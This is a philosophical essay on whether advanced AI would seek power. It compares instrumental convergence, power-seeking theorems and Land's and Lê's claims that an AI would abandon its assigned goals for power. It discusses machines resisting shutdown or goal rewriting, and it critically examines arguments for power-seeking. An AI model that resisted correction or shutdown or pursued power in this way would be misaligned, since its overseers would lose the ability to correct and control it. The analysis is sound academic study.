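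The duality supports Taylor's case less than it might seem to. She reasons that beliefs clearly depend on intelligence, so values, which are interchangeable with beliefs, probably do too. But the woman and her neighbour with the umbrellas can watch the same forecasts for years and still differ as they did before. Learning doesn't change part of what we might call their beliefs, and a defender of orthogonality can say that this part is their values. Taylor herself considers her argument from the duality one of her weaker ones.

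Nobody has measured how oblique real agents are. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which is nearly diagonal, while one of her readers guessed 60 degrees. Taylor says she isn't sure what question she is answering with her number.

Taylor agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that very intelligent agents could still differ in what they ultimately pursue. She takes from Land the idea that becoming more intelligent changes an agent's values as well as helping the agent serve them. Her arguments don't support the further claim, which a follower of Land would want to make, that these changes all lead towards intelligence itself. An agent that makes its preferences consistent, or works out what its goal means in modern physics, needn't come to care more about power. And if some agents don't have separate values and beliefs, there may be no definite answer to whether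 power is their final goal, which is as much a problem for Lê as for Bostrom.

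## What do these theories add to instrumental convergence?

Omohundro and Bostrom already predict much of what Land and Lê expect from advanced AI, without relying on a theory of drives. If a theory of drives predicts the same behaviour, we can't tell from that behaviour whether the theory is true. The table compares the predictions but leaves out Deleuze and Guattari, because the desire they describe doesn't belong to any particular agent.

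| | Omohundro and Bostrom | Nietzsche | Bataille | Land and Lê |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Gather them as a means | Grow and expand | Gather them until growth stops, then spend | Gather them as a form of power |
| Intelligence | Improve it where that pays | Improve it if that brings mastery | No clear prediction | Improve it without limit |
| Creativity | Find better methods | Put old things to new uses | Make room for growth, then face a bigger surplus | Invent without limit |
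| Survival | Protect it as a means | A side effect of discharging strength | Death is one more way of spending | Give it up for something more inventive |
| Present goals | Protect them | Stronger forces impose new ones | No clear prediction | Outgrow them |

### Resources, intelligence and creativity

The columns mostly match in the first three rows, as expected for Land, who took over Omohundro's list. They differ on when an agent would stop. Bostrom's agent weighs every gain against its drawbacks. It might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it, or because the technology would be dangerous if the agent's own control broke down. It might also tolerate some inconsistent beliefs if nobody can exploit them.

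A machine that seeks resources only as a means to its goal could still expand for a very long time. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine will keep checking if it has nothing better to do and doesn't need the resources for anything else it cares about. Expansion far beyond what a task seems to need is therefore weak evidence that a machine has started to want power for its own sake.

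Bataille's prediction that the surplus will be spent is also not very distinctive, because any agent that achieves its final goal spends resources on something that leads to nothing further. The stamp collector gets no return on his stamps, and a machine that turned a planet into paperclips would get none on the paperclips. Bataille adds a new prediction only if he means that agents will destroy things they could have kept or used for another of their own goals.

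### Survival

Neither Nietzsche nor Bostrom has to treat survival as a final goal. Bostrom suggests that software able to copy itself may care little about any particular copy, and may care more about preserving its goals than its body.

These theories differ from instrumental convergence on what survival is for, which matters when an agent can't both survive and achieve its final goal. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer would accept being switched off if its replacement would make more paperclips. A machine that sought above all to discharge its strength might risk destruction in a hard struggle that produced no paperclips.

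### Gandhi and the pill

The sharpest disagreement is over whether an agent would keep its goals. Yudkowsky explains the orthodox view, that it would, with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die, and he can foresee that he would probably kill if he took it. He might be quite happy with the results afterward, but he has to decide with the values he has now.

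The same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it will make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps that goal, but 10 paperclips and 2,000 staples if it lets an engineer rewrite the goal. Its current goal gives staples no value, so it compares 1,000 with 10 and resists the engineer.

Bostrom applies this argument only to final goals, since an agent routinely changes its subgoals when it learns something new. He and Lê could agree that an AI would drop a goal it had held only as a means. They disagree about whether the goal its makers gave it could be such a means, and Lê needs a separate argument to show that it could.

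Bostrom also allows that an agent might sometimes change its final goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trade with it. It might change a goal because others want it to, or because it wants to become, say, more compassionate. It might delete a complicated part of its utility function that it will almost never use, to save storage. People sometimes choose to change what they value too, as when they decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

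Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives a neater exception. An agent called Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right button, and pressing that one makes her want only to press the left again. If she presses the left button, she will then press the right one and return to the left, so changing her goal is the best way to achieve her original goal.

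*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals at all. If this is right, a machine could let its goals change without making a mistake, but it would still have no reason to move towards power in particular. In the cases of promising, storage and the two buttons, the agent's existing goals give it a reason to change them. Land and Lê need agents to give up goals even when those goals give them a reason to keep them, and Land later altered the story of the pill to argue for this.

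### A theorem about power

Researchers have tried to prove some of the predictions that both sides share. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), which appeared at a conference in 2021. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent takes the actions that earn the most reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma).

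They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions:

*power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward obtainable from the state − reward for the state itself)*

The subtraction is there because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction turns a total over time into something like a reward per step.

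Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A switched-off robot stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, ½. A robot that can settle in either of two rooms will pick the one with the higher reward, so its power is the average of the higher of two random numbers, ⅔. With three rooms, its power is ¾. The robot has more power when it has more places to settle, although none of the reward functions includes power.

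These averages depend on which reward functions are likely, and nobody knows that for future machines. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on where it ends up. It can end up switched off or in one of nine rooms, and each of these ten states has a different reward. The "off" state gets the highest reward in a tenth of the shuffles. In the other nine tenths, the robot does best to stay on, whatever the ten rewards are.

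The general theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Roughly, if one set of long-run possibilities contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them are unlike the game's real scoring.

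The result is not true by definition, since gaining power can be a detour from an agent's goal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains an example in which one move leads to a state with power ¾ and another to a state with power ⅔, yet the second move is better for two thirds of random reward functions.

The theorem covers perfect decision-makers in finite worlds that they can observe completely, and real systems don't meet these conditions. It also gives the shuffled reward functions equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

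### Useful to have, or worth going after?

Even if power is useful for nearly every goal, agents won't necessarily pursue it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because he would rather have the time. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what the agent would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed and what else it could do. A machine whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to develop advanced technology, because that would delay the milk.

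This is already a problem for Lê's premise that pursuing any goal means pursuing more intelligence, inventiveness and resources. The milk machine pursues none of these, though more of all three might well have been useful to it.

Gallow then assumes that we know nothing about Sia's desires and treats them as random. In a one-off choice between two acts, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either.

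When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome can have a very high or very low expected utility, depending on what Sia wants, whereas the good and bad outcomes of a less certain act tend to cancel out. On Gallow's assumptions, the spread in an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. This is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two outcomes and 0.5 for four equally likely ones. Among three acts, one with a wider spread is more often the best and also more often the worst. In one illustration, the chances that Sia picks each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

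Gallow finds two more biases, towards preserving desires and towards having more choices later. He finds none towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources as such. Sia may even leave more to chance by making herself smarter, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. So preserving desires is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms, and Land and Lê reject it.

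It is strange to assume that a machine's desires are random, and Gallow does so mainly for the sake of argument. If engineers train a machine for a task, it is probably more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that agents usually care about several things. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To show that AI will disempower humanity, someone would have to show that many agents would pursue power to that extreme. The power-seeking theorems don't show this, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

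Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose we replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are still nine rooms outside, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 90 of every 99 shuffles. By the same reasoning that led us to expect most robots to avoid the off switch, we should now expect most of them to enter Dreamland. We could reply that a sensible machine would see little difference between Dreamland and being off, but then we are relying on what the machine values rather than on a count.

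This is a good objection to the nine-tenths figure in the robot example. It is weaker against the informal argument, because a machine that wants paperclips gains nothing from Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. But the informal argument then assumes that machines have goals about the outside world, and the theorem doesn't show that they do.

Some people argue that AI will seek power because its makers will fail to give it the goals they intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replies that the failure would have to be severe, since a machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave moral reasons. This counts against the idea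 that an AI would misunderstand such an instruction. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do, since a system can know which answer people approve of without acting on it.

### What survives in Tarsney's version

Tarsney defends a more modest claim. On this account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with a random utility function is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position improves on the second in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. It may also accept some risk to get there.

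Tarsney thinks this partly supports the usual claims about survival, information and resources. For example, an agent that survives could still do nothing, which would give it the same prospects as being destroyed. Gallow's view differs partly because it assumes that outcomes are detailed enough to include the agent's own choices. Surviving and doing nothing is then a different outcome from being destroyed, and Sia might care which one happens. As a result, one option rarely offers every outcome the other does.

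Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to ½ and leave the rest at ⅙ each. The table gives the best expected utility that two agents can get in each position, where each agent values good outcomes at 1 and bad ones at 0.

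| | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with one bad outcome | 1 | 0.83 |
| Agent with one good outcome | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, and the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. No single ranking of the two positions by power would predict both choices. The shipping company's designer faced a similar problem in deciding how to weigh resources, options and resistance. Tarsney's agents disagree about which position is more powerful even though they don't want power for its own sake.

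Instrumental convergence gives a better prediction when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would want such power, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up a lot to try. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't hope for that much power.

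Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. There is decent evidence for the shared predictions that an AI will preserve its goals and keep its options open, but less for the prediction that it will gather resources without limit.

### An Aristotelian alternative

Instrumental goals can have a philosophical basis without any theory of drives. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, uses Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people made it and use it that way. Fourie classes AI systems as artefacts because their ends come from designers, training and users.

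Even when an end is imposed, reaching it still requires certain things. A bed, for example, has to be stable and roughly flat. Aristotle calls this *hypothetical necessity*. Similarly, if engineers give a system a long task in a place where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources, even if nobody told it to.

Fourie distinguishes this from accident, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet a debtor who repays him. An AI might similarly gather resources because of a chance combination of its training, a user's request and its hardware. He concludes that people should manage instrumental goals, for instance by shortening the period over which a system plans, because they can't remove them as they would a software bug.

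"Necessity" is probably too strong for many cases. People sleep in hammocks, which aren't flat, and the milk machine can do its job with what it has. Fourie is more useful as a contrast with Lê, who looks for goals in the nature of intelligence. On the Aristotelian account, a machine has no goals of its own and seeks power only because of the ends people have given it. If engineers replaced a long task with one that ends tomorrow, Fourie would therefore expect the machine to gather fewer resources, while a machine that wanted power for its own sake would have no such reason to cut back.

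### Predictions that need a theory of drives

Instrumental convergence already explains why an AI would gather resources, improve itself, invent things or resist being switched off when doing so helps with its goal. More of this behaviour would support Nietzsche, Bataille, Land or Lê only if it continued where it no longer helped.

Reginster's reading of Nietzsche implies that a machine with a will to power would want to overcome resistance. It would therefore take a hard route even when an easy one led to the same result and the hard one would teach it nothing. Instrumental convergence gives a machine no reason to do this. Bataille's theory could be tested on a machine that has stopped growing and could store its surplus without losing anything. If the machine destroyed the surplus with nobody watching, Omohundro's list of drives wouldn't explain why.

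Land and Lê make the boldest new prediction, and we could test it by offering a paperclip machine a replacement. Since Lê expects a higher type of being to sacrifice itself for something more inventive, he and Bostrom would give opposite answers to both of these offers:

| Replacement | If the machine protects its goal | If Lê is right |
|---|---|---|
| More inventive, but wants staples | Refuses | Accepts |
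| Less inventive, but makes more paperclips | Accepts | Refuses |

One machine accepting the staple-maker wouldn't settle the matter. An engineer could have built it to accept, or it might have one of Bostrom's reasons for changing its goals, such as pleasing whoever made the offer. A better experiment would train several machines of increasing ability to want paperclips, remove those other reasons as far as possible, and see whether the more capable ones accept the staple-maker more often. If they did, instrumental convergence wouldn't explain the result, and Land and Lê would have evidence for their view. If all the machines refused, Land and Lê could reply that none was intelligent enough, unless they had said beforehand how intelligent a machine has to be.

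## If every goal requires power, is power the final goal?

Lê and Land argue from what pursuing any goal requires, not from experiments with machines. Lê has made the argument in an essay, a lecture course, a doctoral thesis and a book chapter. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, which Bostrom accepts, and ends with a conclusion he rejects, so at least one step in between must be open to doubt.

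### Lê's argument in steps

The steps are roughly these:

1. An agent can reach a goal only by using some means.
2. Some means help with every goal. Lê lists intelligence, creativity and resources, and calls them power.
3. So any agent that pursues a goal also pursues power.
4. So all intelligent systems have a drive to power, simply because they are intelligent.
5. So power is the true end of intelligence, and the goals we think we are pursuing are means to it.
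6. So a sufficiently advanced machine will recognise this, drop the goal its makers gave it and pursue power for its own sake.

In *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, the outline of a course he taught in Melbourne, Lê (2022) calls the case for the drives a "transcendental deduction", a term from Kant. A transcendental argument starts from something we plainly do and works out what makes it possible. Kant argued, for example, that we couldn't perceive things outside us unless we already represented them in space. An argument of this kind can establish that a condition holds, but it doesn't turn the condition into a purpose, since we don't look at a tree in order to represent space.

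Lê is usually more cautious about machines than about agents in general. In his summary of his 2024 thesis, on the page *Dr Vincent Le* from the ADMS Centre, an Australian research centre, he calls power "the most fundamental goal of all agents" without qualification. But he says only that an artificial general intelligence "might" reject the goals people give it and pursue power instead. The university's shorter record of the thesis suggests that such a machine might not pursue the ends we expect, while the longer summary suggests that it might not be able to. In the chapter "Artificial Will", Lê presents the fifth step as simply following, and in a 2025 seminar on the same material he returns to "might" for the sixth. He presents the sixth step as certain only in "What AI Wants".

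The caution is hard to reconcile with the fifth step. If power already is the final goal of every agent, a new machine will have that goal too, and "might" is too weak. If "fundamental" means only that every goal depends on power, as a house depends on its foundations, the thesis leaves open whether any machine will ever want power for its own sake.

### Creative drives above preservative ones

Lê also complains that Bostrom leaves open which drives on his list would take priority in a conflict. Lê divides the drives into preservative and creative ones. He compares the preservative drives, which include staying in existence and protecting one's final goals from change, to Freud's ego instincts. He calls the creative drives, for resources, invention and greater intelligence, the AI's death drive. He ranks the creative drives higher, so a machine would protect its assigned goal only as long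 as this helped it to grow.

Lê cites two early psychoanalysts to support the ranking. Lou Salomé opened a 1910 book on love by describing single cells that fuse, destroying themselves to form a new being. Two years later, Sabina Spielrein distinguished a "static" drive to preserve the individual from a "dynamic" drive that transforms it, and argued that change always destroys an earlier condition. Lê also cites mothers who would risk their lives for their children, and lovers who lose themselves in the person they love.

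In most of these cases, living things give themselves up for something that resembles them. Spielrein herself describes the dynamic drive as one that preserves the species. A mother who dies for her child leaves behind someone with her genes and perhaps some of her values. Lê's machine would give way to a successor that would not have to share anything with it except an ability to invent.

The ranking also creates a problem for the main argument. An agent that no longer exists, or has lost its goal, usually can't do much to achieve that goal, so the case that the preservative drives serve every goal is about as strong as the case that creativity does. If serving every goal turned a means into a final end, keeping one's goals would become a final end too. A paperclip machine would then want to keep wanting paperclips as an end in itself. Lê avoids this result by excluding the preservative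 drives from what he calls power, but the first five steps give no reason to exclude them.

### Land's version

Land reached a similar conclusion in posts on his blog in the 2010s. In "Against Orthogonality", he objects that defenders of orthogonality treat values as something outside intelligence that it merely serves, although they admit that Omohundro's drives come with intelligence. He argues that those drives are the only real purposes, relying on the claim about "hypertrophy", or overgrowth, as when a muscle gets bigger with use. He adds that looking for purposes outside nature isn't "compatible with techno-scientific integrity".

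Pollack, who quotes this passage in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, finds the claim about hypertrophy plausible if nature is all there is. He considers Land's dismissal of purposes outside nature a statement of faith, and thinks that anyone who wants a purpose that isn't merely chosen must get it from God. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on whether there are purposes outside nature, because an engineer who programs a machine to make paperclips and the program itself are both part of nature.

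Land's two claims are also in tension. Suppose parental love began as a means of getting genes into the next generation and grew into something that parents value for its own sake. It would then be a final value that isn't on Omohundro's list. The more final values arose by hypertrophy, the less likely it is that Omohundro's drives are the only ones. If Land replied that love isn't a real purpose because it grew out of something else, then a desire for power that grew out of a desire for paperclips wouldn't be a real purpose either.

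In "Stupid Monsters", Land doubts that anything clever enough to take over the world could stay devoted to paperclips. He thinks an advanced intelligence is something "whose cognitive performance is (irreducibly) an action upon itself", so it would examine its goals as well as the ways of reaching them. He cites evolution's failure to make people maximise their genes, and Moses's failure to bind people to his commandments in the long run. Yudkowsky uses the same failure of evolution to warn that engineers may fail to give an AI the goals they intend. Both could be right, but the people who departed from evolution's supposed purpose pursued music, religion, stamp collecting and many other things, and only some of them pursued power.

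Land adds in "More Thought" that intelligence, "to become anything, has to be a value for itself". A mind needs some motive to improve itself, but that motive could be another goal, just as a medical student studies hard because she wants to cure people.

DeepMind's Go programs are an awkward case for both Land and Lê. Lê uses them as an example of machine cunning, because they beat the world's best players with strategies nobody had seen before, and a later version became stronger still without learning from human games. Go players compete for territory, the game's nearest equivalent to resources, but the programs would often give up territory they didn't need in order to make a narrow win safer. They became far more inventive at the game than their makers, and their play was still directed only at winning. Lê could fairly reply that a Go program has no way to question its goal. But then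 skill and invention aren't enough to make a system question its goal, and he has to explain what else is needed.

### Needing something and wanting it for its own sake

People need oxygen for every project, whether composing a symphony or robbing a bank, and few people want anything more urgently when they run short of it. But nobody concludes that breathing is the purpose of composing a symphony.

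Lê could object that humans need oxygen only because of how their bodies happen to work, while willing anything at all requires power. Time is a better example, because no agent, human or artificial, can carry out a plan without it, yet the passing of time is rarely, if ever, anyone's ultimate aim. A means does not get closer to being an end by serving more goals. If an agent wants power to make paperclips, and would want it to make staples or symphonies if it had those goals instead, it wants power for the sake of something else in every case.

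The argument also does little to show how much power an agent will want. Pollack gives the example of someone who needs a car to drive to Akron. One car is enough, and more would be a nuisance. An agent needs enough of whatever its goal requires, but Lê writes of "resource maximization". Bostrom has separate reasons for expecting some agents to want more than enough, such as the value of recounting paperclips, but those reasons depend on the goal and the circumstances.

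Lê makes another reversal in the fifth step, going from the claim that power is a means to every end to the claim that every end is a means to power. But reaching a goal often uses up power. Making paperclips takes wire, electricity and machine time, and a machine that has turned everything it owned into paperclips has little left for doing anything else. A man who spends his last savings on a cruise wills something that he knows will leave him weaker.

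Lê has a stronger case when pursuing a goal builds up the pursuer. Lê describes hopeless lovers who write poems and practise being witty for someone who never loves them back. They keep the wit, so in hindsight one could call the love a means of self-cultivation, but most of them would have given up the wit to be loved back.

### The last step

The choice between a factory and one last paperclip is informative because it comes just before a permanent shutdown. Suppose two machines each start with 25 units of power, which might be factories, chips or money. A machine that reinvests everything doubles its power each year, but it can also convert any unit into 10 paperclips at any time. Both machines know that they will shut down for good after two years. The paperclip agent's only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips at the end, while the power agent's is to maximize the units of power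 it holds then.

| | Start | After one year | After two years | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip agent | 25 units | 50 units | 100 units | Accepts the exchange: 1,000 paperclips, no power |
| Power agent | 25 units | 50 units | 100 units | Refuses the exchange: no paperclips, 100 units |

For two years, an observer could not tell the paperclip agent from the power agent. Offering them the exchange early wouldn't help, because both would refuse. The paperclip agent would get only 250 paperclips at the start and can get 1,000 by waiting. We can tell them apart by a refusal only when waiting can no longer bring more paperclips.

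The first three of Lê's steps are true of both machines, since each needed power and pursued it with all its resources. We therefore can't infer from those steps which machine an advanced AI will resemble, and the fourth and fifth steps add no information on that question.

Human behaviour offers similar cases. *Intelligence Reconsidered* repeats a possibly apocryphal story about a record-breaking sprinter who said that running was tiring and painful, so he liked to get it over with quickly. People laugh because they assume a great runner must enjoy running. The essay calls an activity that is an end in itself "autotelic". Such an activity continues for as long as it is enjoyable and sustainable, whereas a purely functional one stops when it has achieved its purpose. Until then, though, a functional activity can look like a passion. If Yudkowsky's aliens paid a million dollars for every paperclip,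 people would build enormous paperclip factories and close them when the aliens left.

A machine might also value both paperclips and power for their own sake. Suppose it gives each paperclip a value of 1 and each unit of power left at the end a value of 2. At the usual rate of 10 paperclips per unit, exchanging 100 units brings it 1,000 and keeping them brings it 200, so it accepts, just as a pure paperclip agent would. An experimenter has to offer worse terms to detect that it also values power. At 1 paperclip per unit, the exchange brings only 100, so it refuses, while the pure paperclip agent still accepts. Accepting one generous offer therefore doesn't prove that a machine places no value on power for its own sake. The rate at which it begins to refuse measures how much it values power relative to paperclips.

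### Misers

Means do sometimes become ends. The usual example is the miser, who once wanted money for what it would buy and now wants the money itself. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill explained this change by association: people connect money with the pleasures it brings so often that they come to desire it for itself. Mill thought the same thing happens with virtue, fame and power, and the last of these supports Lê's argument. Lê finds a version of the idea in Freud, who thought that perversion and sublimation turn means to reproduction and gratification into ends. Lê then generalises the idea to all true ends, and gives travel, flirting and learning as examples.

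So a machine could come to want power for its own sake, at least if it learns roughly the way people do. But the miser doesn't fit the sixth step very well, because his goal changed. He wanted a house at twenty and wants the money at sixty, which is different from discovering that money was his goal all along. Mill also describes money as becoming *part* of what such a person wants, so a machine that changed in the same way might want power as well as paperclips. And most people handle money every day without becoming misers, which suggests that being useful isn't enough to make something wanted for its own sake.

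The reply requires a mechanism that attaches value to a means and keeps it there. Suppose a machine's liking for money starts at 0, and every time money leads to something worth 1, the liking moves halfway towards 1. It rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then about 0.88. This is a crude model of Mill's association. If money then stops buying anything and the same rule still applies, the liking falls to about 0.44, then 0.22, then 0.11, and soon almost disappears. A real miser goes on liking money, so either his learning has stopped or the money has become pleasant in some other way. A machine that plans from a fixed utility function would never develop such a liking, because it works out what money is worth afresh for each plan.

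Lê's larger example is capitalism, which he argues is an artificial superintelligence that already exists and has long treated the means of production as ends. If he is right, the reversal of means and ends has happened at least once. But as with Marx's manufacturer, that would be a fact about the circuit of capital, not about anyone's final goal.

### Goals that an agent can rewrite

People don't usually decide to become misers, but Land and Lê expect an advanced machine to change its own goals on purpose. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* states this expectation fairly carefully. It grants that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible. It denies only that we should expect a machine that reflects on itself and keeps improving itself to stay tied to a "semantically thin" goal that emerged during training. The goal of making paperclips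 is presumably thin in this sense.

This is a reasonable objection to anyone who is sure that a superintelligence would count grains of sand for ever. Taylor's arguments about agents without a neat boundary between values and beliefs support it. The distinction between ends and means can also blur for a more ordinary reason. A busy machine might store "get more chips" as a standing instruction and lose track of why. While the instruction remained in force, there might be no good answer to whether chips were an end or a means. But a more intelligent machine should be better at recovering its reasons, so this confusion should be rarest in the most advanced machines, where Lê expects the reversal to happen.

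A machine that rewrites its goals also needs a standard for judging the new ones. If it chooses the goals that would lead to the most paperclips, power remains a means. If it chooses the goals that would bring it the most power, power was already one of its goals before the rewriting began. If it requires only that its goals not conflict, it has no particular reason to choose power, just as the robot with three drives could have put recharging, exploring or repairing first. The ability to revise goals therefore shows that the original goal may not last, but Land and Lê still need an argument that reflection itself favours power.

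Perhaps the best candidate for Lê is Negarestani's ideal intelligence, which can revise its norms without end and so doesn't know what it will want in a hundred years. If it cares about whatever it will want then, it has good reason to gather intelligence and resources now, because these will help with almost any choice. It might go on doing so for a very long time. But it would still be gathering them for the sake of a goal it hadn't chosen yet, and once it had chosen, it would have a reason to use them.

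### A future without a last step

The example with 100 units works because both machines know when they will shut down. If power keeps doubling and neither machine expects a shutdown, the paperclip agent has the same problem as the machine that saved up goods to destroy them. It might never make a paperclip, and its history would then be identical to the power agent's.

Within the lifetime of anyone now alive, a machine that wants paperclips could be just as expansionist as one that wants power, so the people affected would have little reason to care which it wanted. This is probably the most important point in Lê's favour. But the two machines would still want different things. The one that wants paperclips would refuse faster growth if it had to give up that goal in return, while the one that wants power would accept.

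The paperclip agent also has a reason not to wait forever, since it would then have no paperclips, the worst possible result by its own standard. It could spend half of each year's growth rather than wait for a single final date. Starting with 100 units, it would gain another 100 in the first year, turn 50 of them into 500 paperclips and carry on with 150. In the second year it would gain 150, make 750 paperclips and carry on with 225, whereas the power agent would never make any.

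If the paperclip agent discounts later paperclips by a factor of 0.9 a year, it will start converting its power into paperclips once that power grows by less than about 11% a year. It is hard to believe that growth could stay above that rate forever with a finite supply of matter and energy.

Making paperclips does put the paperclip agent at a disadvantage. If it uses half its growth on paperclips, it grows by 50% a year, while a rival that reinvests everything grows by 100%. After ten years, the rival is nearly 18 times as big. Competition might therefore leave only machines that reinvest everything, but the losing machine's final goal would still have been to make paperclips.

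## Can a theory of drives say what an AI ought to want?

The machine that reinvests everything outgrows the one that makes paperclips, but that doesn't show its goal is better. When Lê calls power the sole end worthy of an advanced intelligence, he is judging what deserves pursuit. Land makes a similar judgement in his blog post "Intelligence and the Good", where he writes that even a confused struggle towards greater intelligence is "immanently 'good'", which he glosses as "self-improving". But we can admit that a burglar who practises is becoming a better burglar without approving of burglary.

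### Two different gaps

Most philosophers take Hume's remark about "is" and "ought", in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), to mean that factual premises alone don't entail a conclusion about what anyone should do. Facts still matter a great deal once an argument includes a premise about what someone should do.

We can close the gap between a tendency and a goal with more facts, such as whether a machine would still refuse to sell its ports just before a permanent shutdown. But such facts can't close Hume's gap between is and ought, because we might know everything the machine wants, and how it came to want it, and still disagree about whether it ought to want those things.

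Lê's prediction about what AI will want therefore needs no "ought", and it could come true even if the result were a disaster.

The claim that intelligence or power is the only goal that isn't arbitrary needs a premise about what agents ought to pursue. A goal can be arbitrary because it could easily have been different, as when an engineer who chose paperclips might have chosen staples. If every possible agent pursued power, that goal wouldn't be arbitrary in this sense. But a goal can also be arbitrary because nothing justifies it, and being unavoidable doesn't justify a goal. Every machine wears out, but that doesn't make wearing out a worthwhile aim. To show that power is justified because it is unavoidable, one would have to add that agents ought to pursue whatever all agents pursue, which is far from obvious.

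Land blames the orthogonality thesis on another of Hume's doctrines, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". This is mainly a theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs move nobody to act without a desire. Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume's theory but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs alone could motivate an agent, it might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. He also allows that there may be moral facts which any fully rational being would understand and obey, but a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability it needs to respond to them.

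### Bostrom and the neorationalists

Lê thinks the two most sophisticated schools of thought about advanced AI are both wrong to deny that a system has any ends "simply by virtue of being intelligent". One is the school of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The other is neorationalism, whose leading figures are Reza Negarestani, Ray Brassier and Peter Wolfendale. Lê blames the is–ought distinction, which both schools accept.

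A course description from the Melbourne School of Continental Philosophy traces the shared commitment to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars as well as to Hume. Sellars distinguished causes from reasons. Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a child who says the same word. But the child also knows that a red ball isn't green, and may take the word back if she learns that the lamp is red. She treats her claim as something other facts can support or undermine, whereas the parrot only responds to a cause.

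Negarestani came to this view after holding one closer to Land's. Kersten (2023) follows his path from speculative realism, through criticisms of Land's accelerationism and Brassier's nihilism, to the Pittsburgh School, a group of philosophers who developed Sellars's ideas. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, Negarestani (2014) argues that anyone who makes a commitment also takes on the commitments that follow from it. For example, a doctor committed to treating patients by need may discover that her waiting list favours those who telephone most often. She then has to change the list or qualify her commitment. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (2014), he applies this to humanity itself, which he wants people to treat as a hypothesis they can revise.

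He extends the idea to machines in an essay for e-flux, an art journal. General intelligence, as he understands it, uses knowledge of what thought is to work out what thought could become and ought to do. Such an intelligence can revise its ends as well as its means, and it need not continue what evolution or its makers began.

In the same essay Negarestani borrows from Sellars the idea of a recipe, which has the form "if you want to make this, then in these circumstances you ought to do that". For example, if you want the dough to rise, you ought to add yeast. Experiments can test whether this kind of "ought" is true, but it gives nobody a reason to want bread. Omohundro's drives have the same form, since they amount to "if you want nearly anything, get resources". Negarestani, again following Sellars, also recognises things that are good in themselves, such as knowledge, general welfare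 and freedom. Lê and Land would need to show that power or intelligence is good in itself, which they cannot do with recipes alone.

Bostrom and Negarestani both separate facts from norms, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions about goals. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could keep almost any final goal. Negarestani would deny that a machine unable to question its goal of counting sand had general intelligence. Part of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. A machine that can't give or respond to reasons might still cover a beach with equipment, which would be the same problem for people living nearby whether or not the machine was called intelligent.

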